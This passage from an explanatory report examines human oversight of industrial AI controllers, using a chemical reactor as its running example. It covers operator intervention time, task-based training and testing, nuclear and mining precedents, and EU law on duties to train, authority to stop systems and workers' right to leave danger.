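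The method's ordinary time of 30 minutes follows a rule for nuclear control rooms, which allows operators about that long before they must act. A chemical plant may have fewer people on shift, less detailed procedures and faster reactions than a nuclear plant. Boring and Blackman advise analysts to compare any estimate with the plant's own history and the results of other methods.

The original data apply even less directly to learned systems. THERP dates from 1983 and the current version of SPAR-H from 2005, long before plants began using the controllers discussed here. THERP's time estimates cover abnormal events that trigger an alarm, but a drifting model may not trigger one for hours. None of the eight conditions directly covers whether an operator can predict what the model will do, or whether someone changed it overnight. An analyst could treat these as complexity or a poor interface,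 but would have to guess the multiplier.

The ranking of the cases is therefore more believable than the exact probabilities. An operator with 12 minutes and a confusing screen will almost certainly do worse than one with an hour and a clear screen, but only drills at her own plant could establish whether she fails half the time or a quarter of the time.

### Using automatic protection to gain time

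Engineers should make a response automatic if the slowest response they can reasonably expect from a person, including the time the process takes to respond, exceeds the time available. This rules out a human response at the robot. A good operator might act in time at the reactor on a quiet day, but the plant also has to plan for two units going wrong at once.

Automatic protection can also give a person more time. Suppose a conventional controller cut the feed by half at 130 °C, and the temperature then took 48 minutes to reach 140 °C instead of 12. The operator would have 45 minutes before the three-minute wait, more than the 30 minutes that SPAR-H treats as ordinary. She could find out why the material was reacting so fast and decide whether to continue, while the trip remained in place in case she was wrong.

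The automatic feed cut would sometimes act when nothing was wrong, and the plant would lose resin each time. It would also be the wrong response to some faults, because where material becomes unstable if it stays hot too long, reducing the feed could increase the danger. Engineers would have to check for such cases before installing the cut, and give the operator a way to cancel it without disabling the trip.

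## What training for operators should contain

If the plant installs the automatic feed cut, the reactor operator will have about 45 minutes to find out why the temperature is rising and choose a response. To use that time well, she has to know this controller and this reactor, and a general course on AI would teach her little about either.

### Three kinds of training

AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI is, how it learns from data and why it can be wrong. Machine-specific instruction covers one system on one site, including what the supplier designed it for, what its screen shows and how to stop it. Certified competence to intervene means an assessor has watched a person carry out the interventions to a stated standard and signed a record with an expiry date.

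A certificate in AI literacy shows that the operator completed a course and perhaps passed a quiz, and a signed instruction sheet shows that somebody explained the controller to her. Neither shows that she can bring the reactor back from 127 °C. If the plant counts her response as a layer of protection, it needs evidence from a performance test.

AI literacy still helps. An operator who knows that models learn from past data will more easily see why a new raw material could cause errors in a model's output. But she could learn that in an afternoon, and most of the training comes afterwards.

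### What workers receive now

In spring 2024, Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, surveyed 5,342 employees in 11 countries, according to EPR's *Worker's AI Skills* (2024). Hippe (2025) reports that 42% needed new knowledge and skills to deal with AI's effect on their work, but only 15% had taken part in training on AI tools or systems in the previous year. The gap is wider for low- and middle-skilled workers, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The survey covered all sectors, and AI use has grown since, so the figures for factories today could be quite different.

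The Manufacturing Institute's *AI Skills Training*, from the education affiliate of the US National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), reports that 19% of manufacturers offer any AI-related training and that 82% of companies think their employees lack the skills to use AI effectively. PwC's *From skepticism to integration* (2026), based on a third-quarter 2025 survey of personnel and operations managers, also found that training was limited.

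The American figures are shares of companies that offer AI training, so a factory counts if it shows its office staff how to use a chatbot, even if nobody on the night shift has had any training. None of these figures separates AI literacy from practice at taking over a machine, so they don't show how many operators have had such practice.

The available courses mostly teach AI literacy. The Manufacturing Institute has six free online courses, funded by Google.org, and hopes to reach more than 40,000 workers and students. The first two explain where AI appears on the shop floor and how it differs from traditional automation. The other four cover how AI systems reach decisions, how they use sensors and cameras, how some carry out several steps on their own, and how jobs may change.

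Two of the courses' objectives directly concern oversight. Learners should be able to compare AI outputs with the actual condition of the equipment and identify outputs that need checking. But no objective covers stopping, overriding or restarting a machine. Learners work at their own pace and earn a digital credential for completing the courses. The Institute's description does not include the number of hours or any evaluation of whether people catch more errors afterwards.

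A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, offers a longer course, *Industrial Artificial Intelligence In Manufacturing*, which takes 24 hours. Participants must attend at least 75% of it, take all the assessments and pass. Applicants should have a degree, or a diploma and three years' experience, and be comfortable reading and writing code. The course therefore suits the engineers who build or adapt the reactor's controller, but few of the people who watch the controller would qualify.

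Unions have begun to teach the subject too. In May 2026, over 60 union leaders, labour researchers and academics attended a conference held by a university labour school and the Pennsylvania AFL-CIO, a federation of unions. Penn State's *What Union Leaders Need to Know about Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes sessions on how AI works and how it affects workers. The conference lasted one day, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to Penn State's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders*. In April, North America's Building Trades Unions and Microsoft announced training for tens of thousands of construction workers at union training centres. Construction Owners' *NABTU, Microsoft Partner to Bring AI Training to Construction Trades* lists the topics as AI literacy, data security and practical uses such as interpreting building codes. The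 conference and the training could help workers ask better questions about AI, but they don't prepare anyone to take over from a particular system.

### Starting from the interventions

To train people beyond AI literacy, a plant should start with the tasks it expects them to do. The NRC takes this approach in its guidance for new types of reactor. An analysis of jobs and tasks identifies the knowledge, skills and abilities that staff need, and the examination is based on that analysis. Applied to an AI system, the method has six steps.

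1. List every intervention the job may require, including the rare ones.
2. For each, write down what the person must know, what they must be able to do, and how quickly.
3. Teach these things, with practice.
4. Test people by having them carry out the interventions.
5. Repeat the practice before the skill fades.
6. Retrain and retest people when the model, a sensor or the process changes.

The first two steps might produce this table for the reactor.

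| Intervention | What the operator must know | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the feed rate | The reactor takes about three minutes to respond; some faults need a different remedy | Set a cap and wait for its effect before changing it again |
| Switch to manual | Which readings to trust; normal values for each stage of a batch | Hold the temperature within 2 degrees of its target for half an hour |
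| Shut down | Material in the reactor keeps reacting after the feed stops, so the stirrer and cooling must stay on | Carry out the steps in the right order |
| Hand control back to the AI | Why she took over, and who has to approve the return | Compare the AI's targets with the current values, switch over and confirm the mode |

Course designers can easily forget the last row, because the emergency seems to be over by then. Herrmann wants the interface to make it obvious when automatic control has resumed, so that users cannot forget to switch back or wrongly believe they have. If the interface doesn't show this clearly, operators have to learn to check it themselves.

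Past incidents, alarm records and operators' own accounts are good sources for the list of faults to cover. The list will still omit faults that nobody has foreseen, so the course should also teach general ways to investigate a strange reading.

### What to teach about the system

The course should describe the system's intended use and limits in concrete terms. For the reactor, these would include the raw materials in the training data, the range of feed rates and temperatures, and any operations, such as start-up, that the supplier did not design the controller to handle. An operator who learns that the training data included no resin made with material from a particular raw material supplier knows which batches to watch, while a general warning that the AI may make mistakes gives her nothing specific to look for.

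EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes two mistaken assumptions that belong in this lesson. People assume that an automated system will stay within the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over control in unusual conditions. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and crashed, killing someone. The reactor's controller likewise kept issuing normal-looking settings for a material it had never been used with. EDPS adds that it isn't enough for operators to know the system's limits, and that the system should have safeguards to keep it within them. For example, the plant could prevent the controller from starting a batch until someone confirms that the raw material is on an approved list.

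Operators also need to know what each known failure looks like on their own screen. EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A supplier can provide the first list of failures, and the plant can add its own as they occur.

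Operators should learn to distinguish sensor faults from model faults. Herrmann gives the example of a car about to park on the soil around a tree. The driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the software doesn't account for such areas. The distinction matters even more in the reactor, because it determines whether switching to manual will help. The operator can use the readings to control the reactor by hand if they are right and only the model is wrong. But if the temperature sensor is wrong, she will repeat the controller's mistake.

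She can distinguish the two with a few comparisons.

1. Compare the controller's temperature reading with the one from the safety system's separate sensor.
2. If they differ, look at a related measurement. When the reactor really is hotter, the cooling water usually comes out warmer too.
3. If all the readings agree, compare the actual feed flow with the controller's target. A difference suggests a stuck valve or a faulty flow meter.
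4. If the flow matches the target, ask whether the target makes sense at this temperature. If it doesn't, suspect the model.

If the controller's sensor shows 120 °C, the safety sensor shows 126 °C and the cooling water is warmer than usual, the controller's sensor is probably reading 6 degrees low. If the 130 °C alarm uses the same sensor, it won't sound until the reactor reaches 136 °C. If both sensors show 127 °C and the flow matches the target, the model is probably wrong. Comparing readings can fail when two faults occur together or when the same deposit coats both sensors, so operators should learn that they may cap the feed before finishing the diagnosis. The airline pilots who followed a faulty altimeter while others worked show why people need to practise these comparisons as well as read about them.

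**Operating mode.** The operator must be able to tell at any moment whether she, the AI or a conventional controller is setting the feed, and whether a temporary cap is still in force. An instructor can test this by freezing the simulator, covering the screen and asking her both questions. At shift handover, the outgoing operator should state the mode, any active cap and the model version.

Operators should practice what to do for several minutes after a stop, since a reactor does not become safe as soon as someone presses the button. They should also rehearse leaving the unit stopped, even if a supervisor who wants the output pushes for a restart. Restarting before anyone knows the cause of the fault can bring it back.

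**Reporting.** Each operator should know whom to call at night with a question about the controller, and what to do if nobody answers. A useful report gives the time, the mode, the main readings, what the AI was doing, and what the operator did and why. It should take a couple of minutes to write, because long reports can discourage people from overriding the AI. These reports also supply realistic faults for the next round of training.

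### Maintenance technicians and safety representatives

Technicians do not usually have to stabilise the reactor, so they can skip much of the practice in manual control. They need to know which sensors feed the model, how accurate each has to be, and how a replacement that behaves slightly differently could affect the model's outputs. They should practise taking a sensor out of service without leaving the AI to act on a frozen reading. The Manufacturing Institute planned separate courses for workers in general and for advanced manufacturing technicians, according to NAM's *MI to Develop AI Skills for the Manufacturing Workforce*.

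A technician's test should end with returning the system to service. For example, the assessor could miscalibrate a sensor by a few degrees and have the technician find the error, correct it, check that the AI is receiving the right value and tell the operator what has changed.

Safety representatives need to understand the system well enough to question the people who chose it. They should be able to read a log of overrides, and if overrides rise after an update, they should ask what changed. They should also be able to tell whether the risk assessment relies on an operator's response, and ask for the test results that support this. They could practise on the records of a past incident, working out what the operator could see at each point before deciding whether she made a mistake. A seven-hour union course might cover the general material, but they would still need a day or so with their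 own plant's documents.

### Nuclear control rooms

American nuclear operators must repeatedly prove that they can intervene. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an operator's licence covers one facility and expires after six years. To keep it active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties.

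Requalification, the training that keeps a licence valid, runs in cycles of up to 24 months. Operators must pass a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The rules list 27 operations and emergencies that operators must practise if they apply to the plant's design, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. The yearly exercises include controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand during start-up and shutdown. The two-year exercises include responding to a malfunctioning automatic control system and a failed nuclear instrument, which closely resemble the model and sensor faults in the reactor example.

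Operators may practise on a simulator if it behaves broadly like the plant and its controls are arranged similarly. Instead of following the list, a plant can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve a programme based on an analysis of the plant's own jobs.

Examiners of nuclear reactor operators separate serious errors from minor ones. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, which came into use for initial licences in March 2022, they identify critical performance deficiencies in the simulator test. An applicant loses three points for one such deficiency. According to an NRC presentation, an applicant with more than one fails the simulator test overall, even if the rest of their work is good.

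The regulator also checks the training. NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) instructs inspectors to observe operators at a typical site four times a year in the control room and four times a year in training or examinations. Every two years, a team spends about 96 hours reviewing the programme. When an operator fails an evaluation, inspectors look at how the employer responded, such as by removing the person from shift duties, retraining them and re-examining them. If half or more of the candidates fail a requalification examination, the NRC may investigate the quality of the training.

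Inspectors also select errors that operators made in the real plant and check whether the employer revised its training in response. Other industries could copy this at little cost. For example, a chemical plant could check each year whether its course would have prepared operators for its three worst interventions.

The scheme shows that an industry can test every operator every year. It does not show how much each part contributes to safety, because every licensed operator goes through it, leaving no similar untrained group for comparison. It also assumes that the plant's behaviour will change little over time. Operators must keep up with changes to the design and procedures, but a plant whose supplier retrains the AI every month would need to update its simulator far more often than a nuclear plant does.

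### Autonomous mines in Western Australia

In 2015, Western Australia's mining regulator published a code for driverless trucks, loaders, drills and other mobile machines, developed with mine operators and equipment makers. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* still presents the code as guidance for the industry. The code is one of the few official documents that describe what people working around autonomous machines should learn.

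*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) says that all personnel should understand what to expect if conditions change, how the site monitors its machines, how to recognise a machine that is not operating as intended, and how to report incidents. Everyone on site should also have general awareness training, including people who never control a machine. A surveyor who walks into an autonomous area could be hit by a truck, and may also be the first to see one take an odd path.

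The code is stricter about assessment. The mine must verify that workers are competent and document the assessment, and should do so before they start work. The mine can take earlier learning into account, although 20 years of driving an ordinary haul truck may not teach someone how a driverless one behaves. It must also have a system for consulting the affected people, retraining them as necessary and reassessing them whenever equipment or working methods change. This requirement fits a frequently updated AI system as well as almost any rule written for nuclear plants or robots.

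However, the chapter on training sets no hours, pass mark or refresher interval, so a thorough simulator test and a short checklist could both count as a documented assessment. The code describes in some detail what people near the trucks should know, but it does not apply to remote operations centres, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the mine. The people in those centres have the job most like the reactor operator's.

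### Robot cells under ISO 10218

A robot cell is a robot together with its tools, safeguards and surrounding workspace. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) says that Part 2 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers how companies design, install, operate and maintain these cells, and the information supplied with them. The company that builds the cell, called the integrator, must give the user a handbook. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says the handbook should describe the whole cell, its intended use, how to set it up for first use, the robot's range of motion and the training the integrator recommends.

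The integrator's recommendations give the employer good material for machine-specific instruction. A trainer could walk operators around the cell with the handbook, mark how far the arm can reach, trigger each protective stop, and have every operator restart the cell from outside the safeguarded area. But the recommendations are not a certification, so the employer still has to turn them into a course and decide what counts as passing.

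A handbook also describes the cell only as the integrator left it. Robotics and Automation News (2026) notes that the danger often comes from how people later use, rearrange or maintain the robot, and that ISO standards do not cover users' duties in detail. The American version of the standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, therefore has a third part for users, which the Association for Advancing Automation published in January 2026. Part 3 covers safe operation, risk assessment and the safety of people in the cell, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. An employer outside the United States could use it as a checklist when a cell changes, for instance when a new vision model replaces the one the integrator tested.

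### An illustrative year for the reactor's operators

The following plan is illustrative, and its hours and pass marks are invented. It covers the five operators who take turns at the reactor. It assumes that the plant has a simulator, the automatic feed cut, a separate shut-off valve for the feed and a conventional controller to fall back on. The operator's screen also shows the temperature from the safety system's sensor.

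| When | What each operator does | Hours | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Learns the system's limits, known failures, modes and procedures at the unit's own screen | 6 | Professional practice |
| Months 1–2 | Practises manual control in the simulator, then every type of fault, with a discussion after each run | 10 | Experiments |
| Month 2 | Takes the first test | 3 | Professional practice |
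| Months 3–12 | Controls the reactor by hand for an hour a month, with the AI's targets hidden | 10 | Bainbridge's argument; interval untested |
| Months 5, 8 and 11 | Practises rare procedures and faults in the simulator | 6 | Experiments; interval untested |
| Month 12 | Takes the second test | 3 | Professional practice |
| After a change | Has a briefing and a simulator run with the new version | 2 | Professional practice |
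| **Total** | | **40** | |

The first hour of each test measures how well the operator can distinguish faults from normal running. She sees 30 recordings of the screen, each with the trend for the previous two hours, and has two minutes for each to decide whether to leave the controller alone or intervene. Ten recordings contain a fault. To pass, she must choose to intervene in at least eight of these and in no more than two of the 20 without a fault.

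In the remaining two hours, she runs the simulated reactor through four half-hour scenarios. Three contain faults from the table below and one does not, and she does not know the order. Each fault is already developing when its scenario begins, so the slow faults fit into the time.

| Injected fault | Right response | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material reacts faster than usual; no alarm | Cap the feed and call the supervisor | Caps the feed before 130 °C |
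| Controller's temperature sensor reads 6 degrees low | Compare the sensors, control by the good one and call a technician | Identifies the sensor within 10 minutes and never raises the feed |
| Feed valve sticks open | Notice that the flow exceeds the target and close the separate valve | Stops the feed before 135 °C |
| New model version overreacts to small changes | Switch to the conventional controller and report the version | Switches within 15 minutes and records the right version |
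| None; ordinary fluctuation | Leave the controller running | Does not intervene |

An operator fails the test, regardless of the rest of her score, if she hands control back to the AI before finding the cause of the fault or gives the wrong answer when the assessor asks who or what is controlling the feed. This rule borrows the NRC's idea of critical errors but is stricter, since a single one is enough to fail. An operator who fails works alongside a colleague until she has had more practice and passed a second attempt.

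The plant should not rely heavily on one person's score. An operator who catches 80% of faults on average would score below the required eight out of ten about one time in three, and one who catches 60% would reach eight about one time in six. The scenarios and the second attempt reduce the risk of a wrong decision, and the average for all five operators is more reliable than any single result.

The scenarios also provide evidence for the layer of protection analysis. Five operators who are each tested on three faults twice a year complete 30 drills a year. If they handled all 30 correctly at the first attempt, the plant could be 95% confident that they fail no more than one time in 10, which requires at least 29 drills without a failure. That confidence would apply only to alert people who know they are being tested. One of the two-hour refreshers should therefore fall at the end of a night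 shift, without counting towards anyone's pass, to measure how much performance drops.

When the supplier changes the model, the two hours of training might consist of an explanation of what is different, a side-by-side run of the old and new versions, and one unannounced fault. The same applies to a new type of sensor or raw material. If the change alters how the operator should intervene, she should retake the scenarios before supervising the unit alone.

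### Cost and evidence

In the first year, the plan takes 200 hours of the five operators' time, an average of 40 hours each. The total is about 2.3% of the 8,760 hours that a round-the-clock post requires in a year. Assessors, the simulator and staff to cover the unit would cost extra. From the second year, operators would skip the initial course and first test but do manual practice every month, which would bring the total to about 23 hours each.

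This is a lot by current standards. NAM's *Manufacturers Invest Billions in Workforce Training* estimates that American manufacturers give existing employees 26.7 hours of training a year on average, and new ones 47.6, across all subjects. In a study for Germany's Hans Böckler Foundation, summarised by the metalworkers' union IG Metall (2026), many employees reported that training gets lost among production and other tasks. The sessions therefore need fixed places in the shift schedule, rather than being left for quiet periods, and someone assigned to cover the unit.

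Experiments support having operators experience each type of failure in training, having them perform rare procedures instead of reading about them, and including cases in the test where the AI is right. But the experiments mostly involved students using conventional automation, so they don't show whether the plant's operators need ten or twenty hours in the simulator, or whether three refreshers a year are enough.

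The lessons on limits, modes, reporting and retraining are based on professional practice and on accidents in which people lacked this knowledge. A company with several similar units could evaluate the programme while introducing it, by choosing at random which units start the simulator sessions first and giving all operators the same test before the remaining units start.

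## Who has a legal right to intervene and who has a duty to train

The illustrative training plan for the reactor takes up about 40 hours of each operator's first year. Different laws determine whether employers must provide anything like this training and whether operators can use what they learned without being punished. These laws deal with four separate things.

A designed capacity to be stopped is a working stop button or command that the maker built into a machine. A duty to train is a legal requirement that an employer teach people the risks and the controls. Assigned authority is the power an employer gives an overseer to override a system or shut it down. The right to leave danger, usually called the right to refuse, is legal protection for anyone who declines or walks away from seriously dangerous work. Stop-work authority goes further and lets any worker halt a task, including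 one that other people are doing.

An operator may have a manual button, permission to press it, or a right to leave the control room without having the other two. The button is of little use if her supervisor has forbidden her to press it, and leaving the room doesn't lower the temperature of an overheating process.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and employers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its oversight rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

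Article 26 binds deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system under their authority. Here, the deployer is usually the employer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They therefore have a duty both to train these people and to give them authority. The requirement explicitly covers skill and authority, two of the five conditions for a successful intervention. The other three, noticing, time and willingness, have to come under "training" or "support". The article doesn't set hours of practice or limit how many units one person may watch, and it leaves employers free to organise their own staff.

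The same article requires an employer to suspend a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if the employer has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when used according to its instructions. This duty falls on the company, and an operator who suspects the same danger has only the powers her employer has given her.

Under Article 26(7), employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This does not give workers a veto, although a collective agreement may give them more rights.

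Article 4 covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

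Measures taken under the new duty must still take account of people's experience and the setting in which they use the AI. But an employer that gave its reactor operators a suitable afternoon course would probably comply, even if one operator learned nothing. Article 4 therefore gives little legal support for a simulator programme.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but chemical production is not among the listed kinds of critical infrastructure. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. This probably covers a scheduler that gives urgent orders to whoever has worked fastest that week, but probably not one that sends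 the nearest free robot to the next shelf.

AI is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus clarified that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the Omnibus's preamble, software intended solely to optimise performance, assist users or automate a task has no safety function.

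Such software may still qualify because of what its failure could cause. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission counted software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, since a failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The draft predates the final wording of the Omnibus, but that wording keeps failure as a separate test.

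It is unclear whether Articles 14 and 26 apply to the reactor's AI controller. Its supplier would say that it optimises production, but its failure could overheat the reactor. It would also have to be a component of a regulated product, and software that a company adds to its own control room may not be one. If it is not, the articles do not apply, however much the plant relies on the operator.

| Date | What starts to apply |
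|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The weaker literacy duty; the separate treatment of machinery |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products; the latest date for the new AI rules on machinery |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028. Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a supplier has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, the duties do not apply to that unit or to later units of the same model unless the design changes significantly. A waterworks could therefore buy an older model in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to train the people who oversee it. Retraining the system overnight might end the exemption,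 depending on how much the system changes.

### How machinery left the AI Act's main rules

Workers are most likely to need protection from an AI system's physical errors around robots, presses and driverless trucks. Since July 2026, the law has treated these machines differently from most other products as a result of four provisions.

1. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I, the list of product laws, to Section B.
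2. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the new Article 2(2) keeps only Article 6(1), on classification, Article 60a, on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Three articles on supervised trials may apply later.
3. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers that the EU's lawmakers have given it, to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act and its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and must apply by 2 August 2028.
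4. Article 26 is in Section 3 of that chapter, and is not on the list.

Section 2 contains Article 14 and the rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions and accuracy. The four other articles require providers to run a quality system, keep logs, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. All of these requirements apply to the company that makes or supplies the machine. A robot maker will therefore have to design its person detector so that someone can oversee it, but the AI Act will not require the factory to give anyone the training and authority to do so.

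The employer's duty to train then seems to rest on workplace-safety law, though this is inferred from these provisions and not stated in the Omnibus. The main EU laws are Directive 89/391/EEC, on safety at work in general, and Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment. The duty under Article 26(7) to tell workers about a high-risk system also no longer applies to machinery, although Directive 89/391 separately requires employers to consult workers about new technology.

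Taken literally, Article 2(2) also removes the literacy duty for high-risk AI in machinery. Article 4 would then cover AI that saves a robot electricity but not AI that keeps the robot from hitting people. Lawmakers may not have intended this, and the exemption may not take effect until August 2028, when the rule that classifies such systems as high-risk starts to apply.

### The dispute over the change

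The case for moving machinery is that two laws could otherwise cover the same component. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

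Trade unions regard the change as a risk to workers. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in Social Europe, attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry that wanted simpler compliance. The ETUC says the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The Omnibus's preamble supports this by listing provisions that let companies include AI checks in their existing risk and quality procedures.

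The ETUC also objects to a two-year wait for replacement rules. This is a weaker argument, because the high-risk duties for products were not due to start until August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 even for products that stay under the Act's main rules. For now, though, machinery makers and workers have lost a text they can read, and no draft of the delegated acts seems to be public. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, have two months to object to an act and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to send them its text by about the start of April 2028, which would leave manufacturers very little time to redesign anything.

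The ETUC's main example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to stop by hand. The ETUC fears that a narrower definition of a safety component could leave such a brake outside the high-risk rules. The current definition appears to include it, because the brake is meant to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people. The missing duty on employers is a greater problem for the driver, and copying the listed articles perfectly would not fix it. The ETUC asks for every relevant safeguard to be moved into the Machinery Regulation, but that regulation governs how machines are designed and built, so it is a poor place for rules on how employers assign and train staff.

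### What makers of autonomous machines must provide

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It has some requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", so the ETUC goes too far in saying that the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. However, the Regulation has no rules on training data or bias, and a model that the maker trained before sale and then froze may not count as self-evolving.

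Makers must ensure that self-evolving machines stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about those decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The control system must also log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. In the ETUC's example, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show why the brake failed. The Regulation would require a record for safety software of this kind, but only so that the maker can prove compliance when an authority asks, and it gives the driver no right to see that record.

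Several requirements concern the person watching. Makers must reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles that include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that operators understand. (An operator under this Regulation is anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, which is close to the everyday meaning.)

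A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and this control must have priority over the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop, which must work in every operating mode and must not restart the machine when released. Under the Regulation, emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them, so a maker that relied on somebody pressing a button within 0.45 seconds, as in the robot arm example, would not comply.

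For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, the Regulation adds the role of supervisor, a person who watches the machine from a distance and not necessarily all the time. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must meet these conditions.

- It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention.
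- It lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and nothing else.
- It allows those actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices work.
- The machine cannot run while the function is inactive.

The supervisor can intervene, but the machine must still perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. This limit suits a job in which people have little time and an incomplete view. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles near it, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

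Read literally, the third condition would prevent a supervisor from remotely stopping a truck after its camera fails, which is when she would most want to. Makers will presumably have the truck stop by itself in that case, but that isn't in the text.

Like the hierarchy of controls, the Regulation ranks training low. Makers must first reduce risks through design and protective measures, then tell users whether they need particular training for the risks that remain. This doesn't require anyone to provide the training, but an employer that ignored a maker's statement that supervisors need simulator practice would find it hard to argue that its training was adequate. The Regulation also allows member states to make rules to protect people who use machines, so a government could add a duty like Article 26's for machinery in its country's factories.

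### The training that European employers already owe

Directive 89/391, from 1989, applies whether or not a machine contains AI. The employer must give each worker adequate safety training, specific to their job, when the worker is recruited or changes jobs, when equipment is introduced or changed, and when new technology is introduced. The employer must adapt the training to new risks and repeat it periodically if necessary. The training must take place during working hours, at no cost to the workers.

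Directive 2009/104 also requires employers to train workers who use work equipment, including on its risks, and to give specific training to those who repair or maintain equipment that presents particular risks. Employers must tell workers about foreseeable abnormal situations and about lessons learned from using the equipment.

These duties are broader than Article 26 in some respects. They cover the reactor's controller even if it isn't high-risk, and they have no exemption for models sold before a certain date. A new controller would clearly require new training, and a supplier's overnight update could too if it changed the risks. The duties are weaker in that they require only "adequate" training. Neither directive mentions automation bias, practice with failures or a test of whether someone can take over, so an inspector would have to argue that training without them is inadequate. The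 directives also don't require the employer to give a particular person authority over an AI system.

For machinery, the gap left by Article 26 therefore mostly concerns the authority to intervene. A factory must still teach the forklift driver about the AI brake, but no EU rule as specific as Article 26 will require it to name someone who can take the whole fleet out of service when the brakes start failing to detect people.

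### The right to leave danger

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, set out the basic right in its Convention 155 of 1981. Workers must not suffer undue consequences for leaving a situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. They must report the danger at once, and the employer cannot require anyone to return while it continues. In 2022, the ILO designated the Convention as fundamental, which commits all member states to respect its principles, even states such as the United States that have not ratified it.

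Directive 89/391 protects workers who leave their workstation in the event of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". A less familiar provision in the directive fits oversight better. If there is serious and imminent danger to themselves or others and they cannot reach their superior, workers must be able to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, using their knowledge and the technical means they have. They must not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless they acted carelessly or negligently.

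An operator alone at night could rely on this provision to shut down a reactor that was about to overheat. It would protect her less clearly if the reactor were at 127 °C with no alarm and a working trip, because the danger might not yet be imminent. It would not apply if a supervisor answered the telephone and told her to keep the reactor running.

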